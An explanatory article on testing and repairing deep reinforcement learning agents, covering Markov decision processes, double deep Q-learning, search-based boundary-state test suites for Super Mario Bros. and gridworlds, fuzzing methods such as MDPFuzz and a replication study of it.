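# Testing and repairing deep reinforcement learning agents as tasks get harder

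## What a trained agent is, and why its average score can hide failures

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error, without being shown the right answers. The agent acts on its surroundings, called the environment, which then change, and it receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, training shifts the agent towards actions that bring more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. Researchers have trained such agents to play games, drive simulated cars and control robots, and anyone who wants to rely on one has to find out when it fails.

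In the video game Super Mario Bros., for example, the agent controls Mario, who runs through a level from left to right and jumps over pits and enemies. The game's state at any moment includes Mario's position and speed and the positions of the enemies. The agent picks an action, such as running or jumping to the right, and the game moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is positive if Mario has got further. An episode is one run from the start until Mario completes the level, loses a life or reaches a time limit. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to turn what it observes into an action. After training, the policy remains as a network with fixed weights that takes in a picture of the screen and outputs an action.

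### States, returns and Q-values

The standard mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process. Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, write it as a tuple $(S, s_0, A, P, R)$, where $S$ is the set of states, $s_0$ the initial state and $A$ the set of actions. $P(s, a, s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R(s, a)$ is the immediate reward. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. A single screenshot of Mario is not enough to serve as a state, because it does not show whether he is rising or falling.

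The agent's aim is a large return, the sum of an episode's rewards with later ones discounted:

$$\text{ret} = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The 2024 Mario study sets it to 0.95, so a reward 20 steps away counts for about 36% of its original value and one 100 steps away for about 0.6%. An optimal policy maximises the *expected* return, which is the average return over all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

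The action-value function $Q^\pi(s, a)$ gives the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards. For an optimal policy the values satisfy the Bellman equation,

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s') \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

which expresses the worth of an action now through the worth of the best action next. An agent that knew $Q^*$ would only have to pick the highest-valued action in each state.

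No table could hold a value for every possible Mario screen, so a neural network approximates the function. Double deep Q-learning, or DDQ, is one way to train it, and it is the basic method in both Mario case studies. It keeps two copies of the network: an online network with weights $\theta$, which training updates continuously, and a target network with older weights $\theta^-$. The agent plays, mostly taking the action with the highest estimated value and now and then a random one, and stores what happened in a replay buffer. Training then draws a random batch of stored transitions. For each, it computes a target

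$$y = r + \gamma\, Q\big(s',\ \arg\max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \theta);\ \theta^-\big)$$

and adjusts $\theta$ to shrink the error $y - Q(s, a; \theta)$. (The 2024 paper prints only $y$ under the name of the error. The subtraction is missing.) At fixed intervals the online weights overwrite the target weights.

The agents use two copies of the network because a network that both selects the best-looking action and scores it tends to select actions it overrates. Suppose two actions are each worth 10, but the network estimates them at 9 and 12. The maximum is then 12, which is 2 too high. Scoring the selected action with a second set of weights removes part of that bias. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), double Q-learning is meant to reduce overestimation, and the target network is meant to slow down a moving target. The 2024 agents also train on sums of ten consecutive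 rewards, so that a death affects the estimates for the states before it in fewer updates.

DDQ corrects its estimates using only the transitions in its buffer. In the 2024 study, the buffer holds 20,000 transitions and each batch contains 32. A situation that comes up once in a thousand episodes makes up almost none of that data, so the network largely extrapolates its values for that situation from more common screens.

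### The Mario levels and the gridworlds

Tappler and colleagues trained their 2024 agents on the first four levels of the game. The agent sees a stack of four greyscale frames, each resized to 84 by 84 pixels, and the stacking supplies the speed and direction that one frame lacks. Its only actions are running and jumping to the right. The reward at each step is

$$\frac{(x - x') + (t - t') + d}{100}$$

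where $x$ is Mario's horizontal position, $t$ is the time left on the clock, and the primed symbols are the values one step earlier. The first term pays for progress. The second is negative whenever the clock ticks. The last, $d$, is −25 if Mario has just lost a life and 0 otherwise.

The penalty for losing a life is smaller than it looks, because it cancels the reward for only 25 units of forward movement. The published learning curve for Level 1, apparently drawn before the division by 100, has a scale that runs to 3,000. A death lowers the score mainly because Mario can't advance any further, so a death near the end of a level lowers it little.

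The other setting in the 2024 study is a set of four gridworlds, small boards of square cells that an agent moves through. Three of them, DistShift1, LavaCrossingS9N1 and UnlockPickup, come from the public Minigrid collection. Tappler and colleagues designed the fourth, ThreeRoomsLava, by hand, with several rooms, doors and fields of lava. The agent again receives an 84 by 84 image, along with an indication of whether it is carrying something. It can turn left or right, move forward, pick up, put down and unlock, but each world allows only the actions needed there. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and 0.025 for entering a new room. It loses 0.01 for each cell of distance remaining to the goal and another 0.01 if it runs out of steps. In worlds with a single room, the agent loses 0.01 per step.

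Goal states and unsafe states both end the episode. Reaching a goal state completes the task. Unsafe states are those the designer wants the agent never to enter, such as Mario losing a life or the gridworld agent stepping into lava, and entering one is a safety violation. Failures include safety violations, but also cases where the agent misses its task without doing anything unsafe, such as when a car never reaches its parking slot. UnlockPickup has no lava, so failures there are never safety violations.

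### What an average leaves out

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a good mean and a bad weakness fit together. Suppose an agent earns 1,000 when it finishes a level and 500 when it dies. It dies in only one situation, an enemy standing at the lip of a pit, which comes up in 2 episodes out of 100. When it does come up, the agent dies 60% of the time. The mean reward is

$$0.98 \times 1000 + 0.02 \times (0.4 \times 1000 + 0.6 \times 500) = 994$$

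or 99.4% of the maximum. An evaluation of 100 episodes would contain no death at all with probability $0.988^{100}$, about 30%. A slower agent that never dies and earns 990 every time would rank below this one. But start every test with the enemy at the pit, and the fail frequency, the share of executed tests that end in failure, is 60%.

One remedy is to score an agent on its worst episodes instead of averaging all of them. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) uses conditional value at risk, the expected performance in the worst fraction of cases. In the invented example, the riskier agent averages 500 in its worst 1% of episodes and 880 in its worst 5%. The slow, safe agent scores 990 on both, so this measure correctly ranks it higher. The test still needs enough episodes for the rare situation to occur, and the score doesn't show where the pit is.

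Real agents show the same gap. In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022) took Mario agents that had trained for 80,000 episodes, twice the recommended number, and placed them in situations that a search of the game had marked as dangerous but survivable. The best agent still failed about 10% of these tests and the worst about 38%. Because the tests were dangerous by design, these figures don't measure how often the agents would die in ordinary play. Across all agents, training stages and test suites, the correlation between mean reward and fail frequency was −0.7. Agents with higher reward usually failed less often, but about half of the variation in fail frequency was not explained by reward. Tappler and colleagues suspected that the penalty for losing a life was too weak to make their worst agent avoid danger.

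Reward becomes less informative as an agent improves. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) give the example of Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Every episode that lasts the full 500 steps earns exactly 500, so the score does not distinguish a comfortable pass from a near fall. They ran 100,000 random tests on each of four well-trained agents and counted 226 failures on Cart Pole, 164 on a simulated moon landing, 56 on Mountain Car (an underpowered car that must rock its way up a hill) and 112 on a walking humanoid. They had chosen agents with fewer than 500 failures, so these rates are not necessarily typical of trained agents. At the Mountain Car agent's failure rate, a 100-episode evaluation would contain no failures about 19 times in 20.

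### Failures in training and failures of the finished agent

An agent fails constantly while it learns, partly because it takes random actions to explore. These failures matter if the agent is a physical robot that breaks when it falls, but they are separate from the failures of the finished policy. *SafeExplorer* (2026) measures both. It counts the total falls over the whole training run, then freezes the final policy and evaluates it without the recovery mechanism that had been catching the agent during training.

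Several testing methods learn from the training log, which records starting configurations and whether the agent passed or failed at the time. These results can be wrong for the final agent. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-ran 4,547 logged configurations with the final agent in Parking, where a car must reach a free slot without a collision. Of these, 71 changed from fail to pass and 20 from pass to fail, and the failure rate fell from 2.6% to 1.4%. About 60% of the failures logged for these configurations no longer occurred.

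For a humanoid that has to stay upright, the overall failure rate hardly changed, from 7.0% to 6.6%. But of 10,658 configurations, 439 had changed from fail to pass and 406 from pass to fail, so more than half of the earlier failures had disappeared and nearly as many new ones had appeared. DonkeyCar, a car that drives from camera images, got slightly worse, with its failure rate rising from 11.5% to 12.8%. Of its 5,162 configurations, 227 improved and 291 deteriorated. Where a simulator or a policy is partly random, some of these changes may be due to chance rather than learning. Either way, an earlier result on a configuration suggests how the finished agent will do there but doesn't guarantee it.

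### What makes a task harder

"Harder" can mean at least four things in this research. One is that the agent has to make tighter manoeuvres. In the first Mario levels, for example, a small error in the timing of a jump matters more when the next pit is close. In the 2024 study, Tappler and colleagues describe Levels 1 and 4 as having a few scattered obstacles, Level 2 as having pits and obstacles close together, and Level 3 as having many pits. Their search for dangerous situations yielded 31 test cases on Level 3, which is relatively short, and 16 on Level 4.

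A task can also be hard because it consists of a long chain of subtasks. In UnlockPickup the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door, put the key down and pick up a box, in that order, though no single step requires precision. Sparse reward is a separate difficulty, because an agent that earns little from anything it does at first has little to learn from. The two difficulties often occur together. Fetching a key can take the agent further from its goal and so lower its reward for a while, and Tappler and colleagues attribute plain DDQ's trouble in UnlockPickup and ThreeRoomsLava to the combination of sparse reward and the required sequence.

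The fourth sense is the number of input dimensions, which depends on which input is counted. A Mario agent observes 28,224 pixel values (four frames of 84 by 84), but testers usually count the numbers that specify a test's starting configuration, because they have to search that space. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared fuzzing methods, which automatically generate many varied test inputs, on three tasks: Mountain Car (2 such numbers), a two-legged walker on rough ground (15) and the driving simulator CARLA (66). These tasks also differ in many ways other than the number of dimensions.

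| Task | Numbers per test | Learning algorithm | Network weights | Failure rate under random testing | Initial test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 2 | Deep Q-Network | 134,000 | 1.1% | 10,000 |
| BipedalWalker | 15 | Truncated Quantile Critics | 690,000 | 1.6% | 1,000 |
| CARLA | 66 | Proximal Policy Optimization | 1.5 million | 7.2% | 100 |

If a fuzzing method does better in CARLA than in Mountain Car, the reason could be a difference in any of these columns, or that driving in traffic is a different task from rocking a car up a hill. The Mario levels have the same problem on a smaller scale, since they differ in length and layout as well as in their pits. Studies in this field rarely vary one kind of difficulty alone. The 2022 Mario study comes closest, because Tappler and colleagues gave their agents different sets of actions, a factor that is not on the list. The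 agent that could only run fast and jump to the right failed 10% of the tests, while the agent with the largest set of moves failed 38%.

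## Finding dangerous situations by searching the game

In the 2022 study, Tappler and colleagues found dangerous situations automatically. They had a simple search program play the level and recorded where it died before it found a way through. They then put each trained agent in those places to see whether it would survive.

The search program tries an action, checks the result and goes back if Mario dies, without any learning. Tappler and colleagues took the idea from Mario and NetHack competitions, where programs that used explicit rules and search had found solutions faster than neural networks. The program only has to be able to try actions from a given state, recognise a state it has already visited, and detect whether Mario has finished the level or lost a life. It doesn't need to be given the rules of the game or its probabilities.

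### The search, step by step

The program uses depth-first search, which follows one line of play to its end before trying another. In each state, it takes the first action on its list and moves to the state that follows. If that state is unsafe, the program marks it as explored and goes back one step to try the next action. It skips any state it has visited before, because otherwise it could get stuck in a loop. Once it has tried every action in a state without reaching a goal state, it marks that state as explored and goes back another step. It stops at the first goal state it reaches.

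The states that the search visited but did not mark as explored form the reference trace, a path from the start to the goal. This path need not be a fast way through the level. A state on the trace is a boundary state if the search tried a failing branch from it before finding the one that worked.

Tappler and colleagues illustrate this with eleven states, $s_0$ to $s_{10}$, and two actions, $a$ and $b$. The search takes $a$ from $s_0$ to $s_1$, and $a$ again to $s_2$. That branch contains $s_2$, $s_3$, $s_4$ and $s_5$, and nothing in it leads to the goal, so the search marks all four as explored and returns to $s_1$. There it tries $b$ and reaches $s_6$. Action $a$ then leads to $s_7$, and another $a$ leads into a second failing branch, made up of $s_8$ and $s_9$. Back at $s_7$, action $b$ reaches the goal, $s_{10}$. The reference trace is

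$$s_0 \xrightarrow{a} s_1 \xrightarrow{b} s_6 \xrightarrow{a} s_7 \xrightarrow{b} s_{10}$$

and its boundary states are $s_1$ and $s_7$, where $a$ led only to failure and $b$ led on.

The search never tried $b$ in $s_0$ or $s_6$, because $a$ worked. If $b$ sends Mario into a pit from $s_0$, then $s_0$ is just as dangerous as $s_1$, but the search doesn't record it. The search would also have missed the danger in $s_1$ if it had tried $b$ there first and still reached the goal from $s_6$. So the list of boundary states depends partly on the order in which the search tries actions, and it is normally incomplete even along the reference trace.

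The 2022 study formally defines a *bad* state as one from which every policy reaches an unsafe state with probability 1. For example, Mario is in a bad state when he has run off the edge of a pit and is falling but hasn't yet lost the life. A boundary state is not bad itself but has at least one action that may lead to a bad state. In their 2024 paper, Tappler and colleagues instead describe a boundary state as a branching point on the reference trace to which the search backtracked. The program detects these branching points, which don't always satisfy the formal definition.

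### Allowing for chance

If the same action can have different results, trying it once is not enough. Suppose the rarest result has probability $p$. The chance that it never appears in $n$ tries is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to $1-c$, where $c$ is the desired confidence, and solving for $n$ gives the number of repetitions:

$$\text{rep}(c, p) = \frac{\log(1-c)}{\log(1-p)}$$

For $c = 0.9$ and $p = 0.1$ this is 21.85, so the search has to try each action in each state 22 times.

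The tester has to know or guess $p$. If the rarest result has a probability of 1%, then 22 tries reveal it only about 20% of the time, and the formula gives 230 tries instead. Tappler and colleagues also write that this number of repetitions ensures that the search observes all possible states with probability at least $c$. That claim is too strong, because the formula covers one rare result at a time. If a level has 50 rare results, each with a probability of 10%, then 22 tries per action would reveal all 50 less than 1% of the time. Using 59 tries would raise this to 90%, so the fix takes fairly little extra computation as long as $p$ is not tiny.

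### Three test suites

Tappler and colleagues built three kinds of test suite from the boundary states. Each test case is a sequence of actions that brings Mario to some point in the level, where the agent takes over.

| Suite | Where the agent takes over | Tests per boundary state | In the small example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | At the boundary state | 1 | $s_1$ and $s_7$ |
| Interval, size $w$ | At each state of the reference trace up to $w$ steps before or after | $2w + 1$ | For $w = 1$: $s_0, s_1, s_6$ and $s_6, s_7, s_{10}$ |
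| Action coverage, length $k$ | After each possible sequence of $k$ actions, starting $k$ steps before the boundary state | (number of actions)$^k$ | For $k = 1$: $a$ or $b$ from $s_0$, and $a$ or $b$ from $s_6$ |

The interval suite is adapted from ordinary software testing, where testers check a program that should accept numbers up to 100 by trying 99, 100 and 101. A state past the boundary, the equivalent of 101, is not useful for testing an agent because the agent can only lose from there. The interval suite therefore moves backwards and forwards only along the reference trace. In the small example, one of its tests brings the agent to the goal, leaving it nothing to do.

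The action-coverage suite puts the agent in states that the reference trace doesn't pass through, but it grows quickly. With $k = 2$, it creates 4 test cases per boundary state for two actions and 25 for five actions. With five actions and $k = 3$, it creates 125. Level 3 of the 2024 study had 31 simple test cases. For a level with that many boundary states, the five-action suite with $k = 2$ would have 775 cases, before any repetition. On the second Mario level in the 2022 study, the $k = 2$ suite for the agent with the most actions was still running when Tappler and colleagues had to submit the paper.

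The suites also differ in whether the agent is guaranteed a way to pass. In a deterministic game, the rest of the reference trace shows that a safe continuation exists for simple and interval tests. Action-coverage tests have no such guarantee, because their $k$ arbitrary actions might run Mario off a ledge just before the agent takes over. Mario is still alive at that point, so the test is valid under the 2022 rules, but the agent will fail whatever it does. Some failures on this suite may therefore not be the agent's fault.

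### How a test runs

To run a test, the tester starts the level from the beginning, replays the stored actions and then lets the agent choose the next $l$ actions. The test fails if the agent reaches an unsafe state within those $l$ steps and passes otherwise. If the replay keeps ending in a goal or unsafe state before the agent can act, the test is invalid.

In the 2022 experiments, Tappler and colleagues set the number of steps per test, $l$, to 40 and ran each test 10 times because they treated both the game and the agent as partly random. The number of steps has to be considerably larger than the shortest route to the next unsafe state, or an agent could pass because time ran out. In 2024 they added an upper limit, making each test short enough that the agent would not reach the next boundary state, so that each test measured how the agent handled one danger.

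A pass means only that the agent stayed alive. An agent still passes if it gets stuck in front of an obstacle for all 40 steps, although it will never finish the level.

Ten repetitions give only a rough estimate for a single test. An agent that dies 10% of the time in some situation will survive all 10 runs about 35% of the time. The 2022 results show this kind of chance effect at one boundary state, where an agent failed in the simple suite but not in the interval suite, although the interval suite contains the same test.

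In the 2024 study, Tappler and colleagues also replaced the agent's choice with a random action with probability 0.01 at each step. They did this partly for coverage, since an agent that is occasionally pushed off course visits more states. They also wanted to measure how much room for error an agent leaves. In the ThreeRoomsLava gridworld, some cells next to lava are dangerous but are not boundary states, because the reference trace does not go through them. An agent that walks beside the lava may never step in by itself, but one random action can push it in, so an agent that keeps its distance gets a better score.

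In a test of 40 steps, the tester would draw at least one random action about a third of the time. With only two actions to choose from, half of those draws would match what the agent was going to do, so the tester would change the agent's action in about 18% of tests. A failure may therefore come from the agent's own choice, from a random action that killed Mario directly, or from the agent's failure to recover after one that did not. This means the fail frequencies of the 2022 and 2024 studies are not directly comparable.

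### What the 2022 tests found

Tappler and colleagues tested three agents on the first level. The *2-moves* agent could only run fast and jump to the right. The *basic* agent could also run slowly to the right and run to the left. The *right-complex* agent had the largest action set. It could do everything the basic agent could except run left, and it could also press up and down. The search used only the *2-moves* agent's actions and took a few minutes on a laptop, whereas training the agents took several days on a computing cluster.

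Every suite found safety violations in every agent. The failure rates of 38% for the right-complex agent and 10% for the 2-moves agent come from the simple suite. The right-complex agent failed least often at the first boundary states in the level, which agents reach most often in training. The interval suite also found failures that the simple suite had missed at the third and fourth boundary states, so moving the handover point by a few steps was sometimes enough to make this agent fail.

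A larger action set gives an agent more to learn in the same number of episodes, and Tappler and colleagues suggest that it may hurt robustness. But the tests may also have favoured the 2-moves agent, so part of the gap between 10% and 38% may reflect how familiar the tests were. The search built every test from fast runs and jumps to the right, which is the only way this agent plays. An agent that usually slows down before a pit would be at the edge at full speed, perhaps for the first time. Failing there is still a real weakness if the agent could have survived.

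The second level was harder for all three agents. It has more boundary states, and at several of them even the 2-moves agent, again the safest, failed almost every time.

The penalty for dying was 25, five times the largest reward for a single step. Tappler and colleagues tested whether making it heavier relative to the available rewards would make the agents safer. Their new scheme kept the penalty at 25 and gave 10 for completing each of five segments of the level, 10 for a power-up and 1 for defeating an enemy. After 20,000 episodes, the new agents mostly failed more often than agents trained with the normal reward. The only exception was the right-complex agent on the simple suite. That agent also became safe at one boundary state where it had previously failed. But the new scheme gives rewards rarely, and these agents also played worse in general, so it's unclear from this experiment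 whether a larger penalty alone would help.

The correlation of −0.7 between reward and fail frequency also needs careful interpretation. It comes from twelve policies (three agents at four stages of training), each tested with several suites. Training time alone could explain much of it, since agents tend to earn more and die less as they learn. Among agents at the same stage, the correlation could be positive. After 20,000 episodes, for example, the basic agent was the safest of the three but earned the least reward.

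The correlation has a further problem if Tappler and colleagues calculated it from the rewards earned in the tests themselves, as their plots suggest. Some negative correlation is then almost guaranteed, because a death in a test subtracts 25 from the reward and ends the run. Either way, the correlation doesn't show that a high score in ordinary play makes an agent safe, or that training for more reward will remove the remaining failures.

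### The search has to finish the level

The method cannot find boundary states or create tests without a reference trace. The search succeeded on all four levels in the 2024 study. Tappler and colleagues report that it took 8 seconds for Level 1, 18 for Level 4, 75 for Level 3 and 153 for Level 2. They describe the two slowest levels, 2 and 3, as requiring tight manoeuvres. Each of the gridworlds took less than a fifth of a second.

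These times are short partly because a mistake in Mario usually has quick consequences. If Mario jumps too late, he dies within a few steps, so the search only has to go back that far to correct the jump. A mistake that has no effect until 30 steps later can take much longer to correct. With two actions per step there are $2^{30}$, or about a billion, ways to play those 30 steps, and the search may have to work through a large part of them before it gets back to the mistake. Treating similar states as the same can shorten the search. Tappler and colleagues suggest, for example, ignoring the time on the clock. But if two merged states differ in a way that matters, the search may skip a state that would have led to the goal.

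If the search fails, a recording of a human player could serve as the reference trace. Tappler and colleagues mention such recordings as a starting point for generating varied traces. But a successful recording has no failed branches, so it would provide a route through the level without showing where the dangers are.

### The replay has to reach the same state

The test cases are lists of actions, so they work as intended only if the same actions lead to the same place each time. If each step had a 1% chance of going differently, only 37% of replays would still be on the original path after 100 steps. The 10 runs of a test would then start from different states, and the fail frequency would combine their results. The search also accepts any result that leads towards the goal, even a lucky one, so a reference trace may contain a jump that works only one time in ten.

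*Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by storing the state itself instead of the actions that lead to it, along with a key that fixes all later random events in the simulator. It also makes each policy deterministic by always taking the policy's most likely action. A given policy then behaves identically every time it runs the test. However, a test with a fixed key shows only one possible outcome, so estimating how often an agent fails from a given state still requires several keys.

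Betten and colleagues also keep a test only if at least one of several trained policies passes it. A pass proves that the test is possible, and an impossible test provides no information about an agent's quality. However, the rule also discards possible tests that every policy in the set fails, and those might be the most interesting ones. In a deterministic game, a reference trace avoids this problem because it proves that a safe continuation exists even if every trained agent fails.

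### One trace covers one route

All the simple and interval tests lie on a single path through the level. If an agent usually jumps onto a high platform where the reference trace stays on the ground, the tests don't cover the dangers it will meet and may count failures in places it never visits.

Tappler and colleagues also tested their agents away from the reference trace, but there they measured reward, not safety. They varied the trace with a genetic algorithm and started the agents at points along the resulting traces, first after 20 steps, then after 40, and so on. They then compared the agents' reward with the reward from the traces. When the agents took over early in the level, only the 2-moves agent trained for 80,000 episodes did better than the traces.

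Using only two moves for all three agents narrows the search further. A state where both moves are fatal may be harmless to an agent that can also stop and run left, so a boundary state from this search is not necessarily dangerous for the basic agent. The search also can't find dangers that only the additional moves create.

A search for solutions can use the agent's own actions instead. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) does this with a tool called AIProbe. It generates many environments, such as lava grids from 3 by 3 to 50 by 50 cells with varying amounts of lava, and many of these may have no safe route. An independent planner with the same actions as the agent tries to solve each task. When the agent fails, AIProbe attributes the failure to the agent if the planner found a safe plan, and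 to the environment if it didn't.

Mehta and colleagues assume that they have a simulator and that each action always has the same effect. A plan that works proves that the task is possible. Their planner stops at a maximum depth, however, so an unsuccessful search is weaker evidence that the task is impossible, because a longer plan may exist.

### Why a backtracking point is only evidence

The 2022 search can also mistake a recoverable step for a fatal one. Suppose an agent in state $x$ can step to state $y$. In $y$, one action is fatal and the other leads back to $x$. The search goes from $x$ to $y$, finds the fatal action, and skips the other because it has already visited $x$. It marks $y$ as explored and returns to $x$. If another action in $x$ then leads to the goal, the search records $x$ as a boundary state, as if stepping to $y$ had been fatal, even though an agent in $y$ could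 go back to $x$.

This can happen in a gridworld, where an agent can retrace its steps, but not to a Mario who only moves right and whose clock is always running down. Something similar can happen in Mario if the program ignores the clock. If Mario runs into a wall and stays there, the search recognises the repeated state and backtracks, and the branching point then marks a dead end that doesn't threaten Mario's life.

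With a complete model of the environment, a tester could check each boundary state properly. Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, give every state a value of 0 or 1. States that count as failures have the value 1, and for every other state

$$V(s) = \min_{a} \max_{s' \in T(s,a)} V(s')$$

where $T(s,a)$ is the set of states that action $a$ might lead to. The formula takes the best action and assumes the worst result. A value of 0 means that some policy avoids failure whatever happens, and a value of 1 means that no policy can guarantee this. A *fault* is then a choice by the agent, in a state with value 0, that might lead to a state with value 1.

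This definition of safety is stricter than the one in the 2022 study. If Mario has a 99% chance of dying whatever he does, his state has the value 1 here but is not bad by the 2022 definition, which requires certain death. The two definitions agree for deterministic games.

These values are hard to calculate. One method works backwards from the failure states and takes time proportional to the size of the model, but Schmalz and Jain found it unusable in practice because there were too many lost states to work through. An earlier depth-first method, TarjanSafe, is usually fast because it often needs to look at only a small part of the model, but its running time grows exponentially in the worst case. Schmalz and Jain prove this with a task that contains no failures. It has $d$ layers, $2d + 2$ states and $2^d$ paths, all of which lead back to the start. TarjanSafe can't confirm that any state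 in the loop is safe until it has finished with the whole loop, so it has to follow every path. With 30 layers, it has to follow over a billion paths through 62 states.

The 2022 search avoids this problem by never entering a state twice, which is also why it can misjudge $y$. Schmalz and Jain propose iPI, which starts from an existing policy and changes it only where it turns out to be unsafe. Its running time never grows exponentially. It was about as fast as TarjanSafe on earlier test problems and far faster on a version of Flappy Bird. However, iPI only works when every possible result of every action is known, and the 2022 search can only try actions in Mario and observe the results.

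A model also helps with the agent's passes. Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, point out that search-based tests are good at revealing unsafe behaviour but give no assurance when an agent passes, because they have no proper measure of what they have covered. Two of the authors, Tappler and Könighofer, had also worked on the 2022 method. Their new method ranks every state by how much the choice of action matters there:

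$$\text{rank}(s, n) = \max_{a, a'} \big( e_{opt}(s, a, n) - e_{opt}(s, a', n) \big)$$

Here $e_{opt}(s, a, n)$ is the highest achievable probability of staying safe for $n$ steps after taking action $a$ in state $s$. In a deterministic game with no limit on $n$, a true boundary state has rank 1, since one action keeps safety possible and another makes it impossible. In a game with chance, the rank can be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the method also distinguishes serious dangers from slight ones.

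The method checks what the agent does in the highest-ranked states, removes the actions the agent didn't choose from the model, and recalculates the probabilities. It also calculates what would happen if the agent chose the worst action in every unchecked state. If a state is safe even then, the agent is provably safe from there, as long as the model is right. Pranger and colleagues tested the method on a gridworld with 196 states and slippery floor around the lava. For an agent that had always started training from the same place, they needed 33 checks to classify every state, 145 as safe and 51 as failing. A second agent, trained from random starting points, was safe wherever safety was possible.

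Pranger and colleagues also tested policies for steering a drone between buildings, in a model with 25,517 states. Under the strongest simulated wind, the drone's policy was unsafe in 775 states where a safe choice existed. For the Atari game Skiing, the model had about 2.2 million states and the full method took about two hours. They also tried grouping similar states and testing a fifth of each group, which cut the number of tests by up to a factor of five. But if no tested state in a group fails, the method counts the whole group as safe, so it can miss a failure in an untested state.

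## Searching for the inputs on which one agent fails

A search for boundary states depends on the game, not on the agent, so it gives the same tests for every agent. But two agents trained on the same task can have different weaknesses. To find one agent's weaknesses, a tester can run the agent and use each result to choose the next test. This method doesn't require a search program that can finish the task, but it also provides no reference trace, so the tester needs some other reason to believe that the agent could have passed a test it failed.

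### The fuzzing loop

Many of these methods are fuzzers. In ordinary software testing, a fuzzer feeds a program large numbers of slightly altered inputs until it crashes. For an agent, the input is usually a starting configuration, such as the positions of all the cars in a driving simulator. The fuzzer keeps a pool of configurations, called seeds, which it first fills by random sampling. It then repeats these steps:

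1. Choose a seed from the pool.
2. Mutate it with a small random change, and reject the result if the environment doesn't allow it.
3. Run the agent from the new configuration until it fails or reaches a step limit.
4. Score the run.
5. If the agent failed, save the configuration as a failed test. If it didn't, add the configuration to the pool when its score looks promising and discard it otherwise.

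The fuzzers differ mainly in how they choose seeds and what they count as promising. They all work best when failures are close to other configurations where the agent does badly, because a few small changes can then turn a near miss into a failure.

### MDPFuzz: low reward and unfamiliar states

Several later fuzzers build on *MDPFuzz*, which Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021) designed for agents whose inner workings the tester can't see. It needs only the states the agent passes through and the total reward of each run.

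MDPFuzz changes only the start of an episode, because a change halfway through could produce an impossible sequence, such as a car that jumps sideways between two frames. Pang and colleagues also found that a single bad decision rarely matters. In the driving simulator CARLA, they forced the car to steer fully left or right in randomly chosen frames of 100-frame runs. The car had no collisions in 1,000 runs with one such frame each, but it crashed in 11.5% of runs when half of all frames were changed. Their oracle therefore counts only serious outcomes, such as a collision or a fall, as failures, and not odd actions.

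To choose seeds, MDPFuzz calculates how sensitive the agent is to a small change in the start:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{|r - r_\Delta|}{\lVert \Delta S \rVert_2}$$

Here $r$ is the total reward from the seed, $r_\Delta$ is the total reward after a small random change $\Delta S$, and the denominator is the size of that change. If two seeds have sensitivities of 200 and 10, the fuzzer picks the first seed 20 times as often as the second.

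After a run without a failure, MDPFuzz keeps the new configuration in either of two cases. One is that the agent earned less than it did from the original seed. The other is that the run went through an unfamiliar sequence of states, which MDPFuzz judges by estimating how densely earlier runs cover that sequence:

$$p(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{M-2} \frac{p(s_t, s_{t+1})}{p(s_t)}$$

Each fraction is the estimated density of the next state given the present one. Because of the Markov property, MDPFuzz needs only a model of single states and a model of pairs of neighbouring states, rather than a model of whole sequences. It updates both as new sequences come in. It treats a density below a threshold, 0.01 in the original experiments, as unfamiliar. In a CARLA test, calculating the density took 0.25 seconds however many sequences the fuzzer had already seen, while comparing a new sequence directly with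 3,000 earlier ones took 157 seconds.

Pang and colleagues tested five systems, not all of them trained by reinforcement learning. Each test consisted of random sampling, normally for two hours, and then 12 hours of fuzzing. Over three repetitions, MDPFuzz found an average of 162 crashes by a reinforcement learning agent in CARLA, from about 3,500 mutated configurations. On average, it also found 124 falls by the two-legged BipedalWalker from 6,600 configurations, and 81 collisions from 531,000 configurations in Coop Navi, where three agents have to reach landmarks without colliding.

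Pang and colleagues built the environments so that these tests should always have a solution, but nobody searched for one for each test. In CARLA, the agent's car starts at rest and the other cars won't run into it, so it can avoid a crash by staying still. In BipedalWalker, the ground starts flat and there is always a flat stretch between two obstacles.

Pang and colleagues compared their method only with a version that used reward alone and ignored the density, which found fewer crashes. On ACAS Xu, a set of neural networks that tells an aircraft how to avoid other aircraft, the reward-only version had almost stopped finding new crashes after four hours, while the full version found 37 more in the remaining eight. They took this as strong evidence that looking for unfamiliar sequences helps.

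### What the replication confirmed

In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024) checked these results. They first ran the original code, before and after fixing its bugs, and then reimplemented both versions of the fuzzer from the published description.

The original code had serious problems. In Coop Navi, it put a reference to each starting state in the pool instead of a copy. The stored state then changed as the agents moved, so the pool filled up with the final states of episodes. In BipedalWalker, about 20% of mutations changed nothing. The code included a reward-only version only for BipedalWalker, and that version was slowed down by calculating densities it didn't use. The density calculation also capped each fraction at 1, which the published formula does not do.

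With the bugs fixed, the reward-only version found more failures than the full version in every original environment except CARLA, partly because it was faster. In those three environments, it ran as many tests in under 6 hours as the full version ran in 12. Mazouni and Gotlieb suspect that Pang and colleagues had left the density calculation running in their reward-only version, which would have removed this speed advantage.

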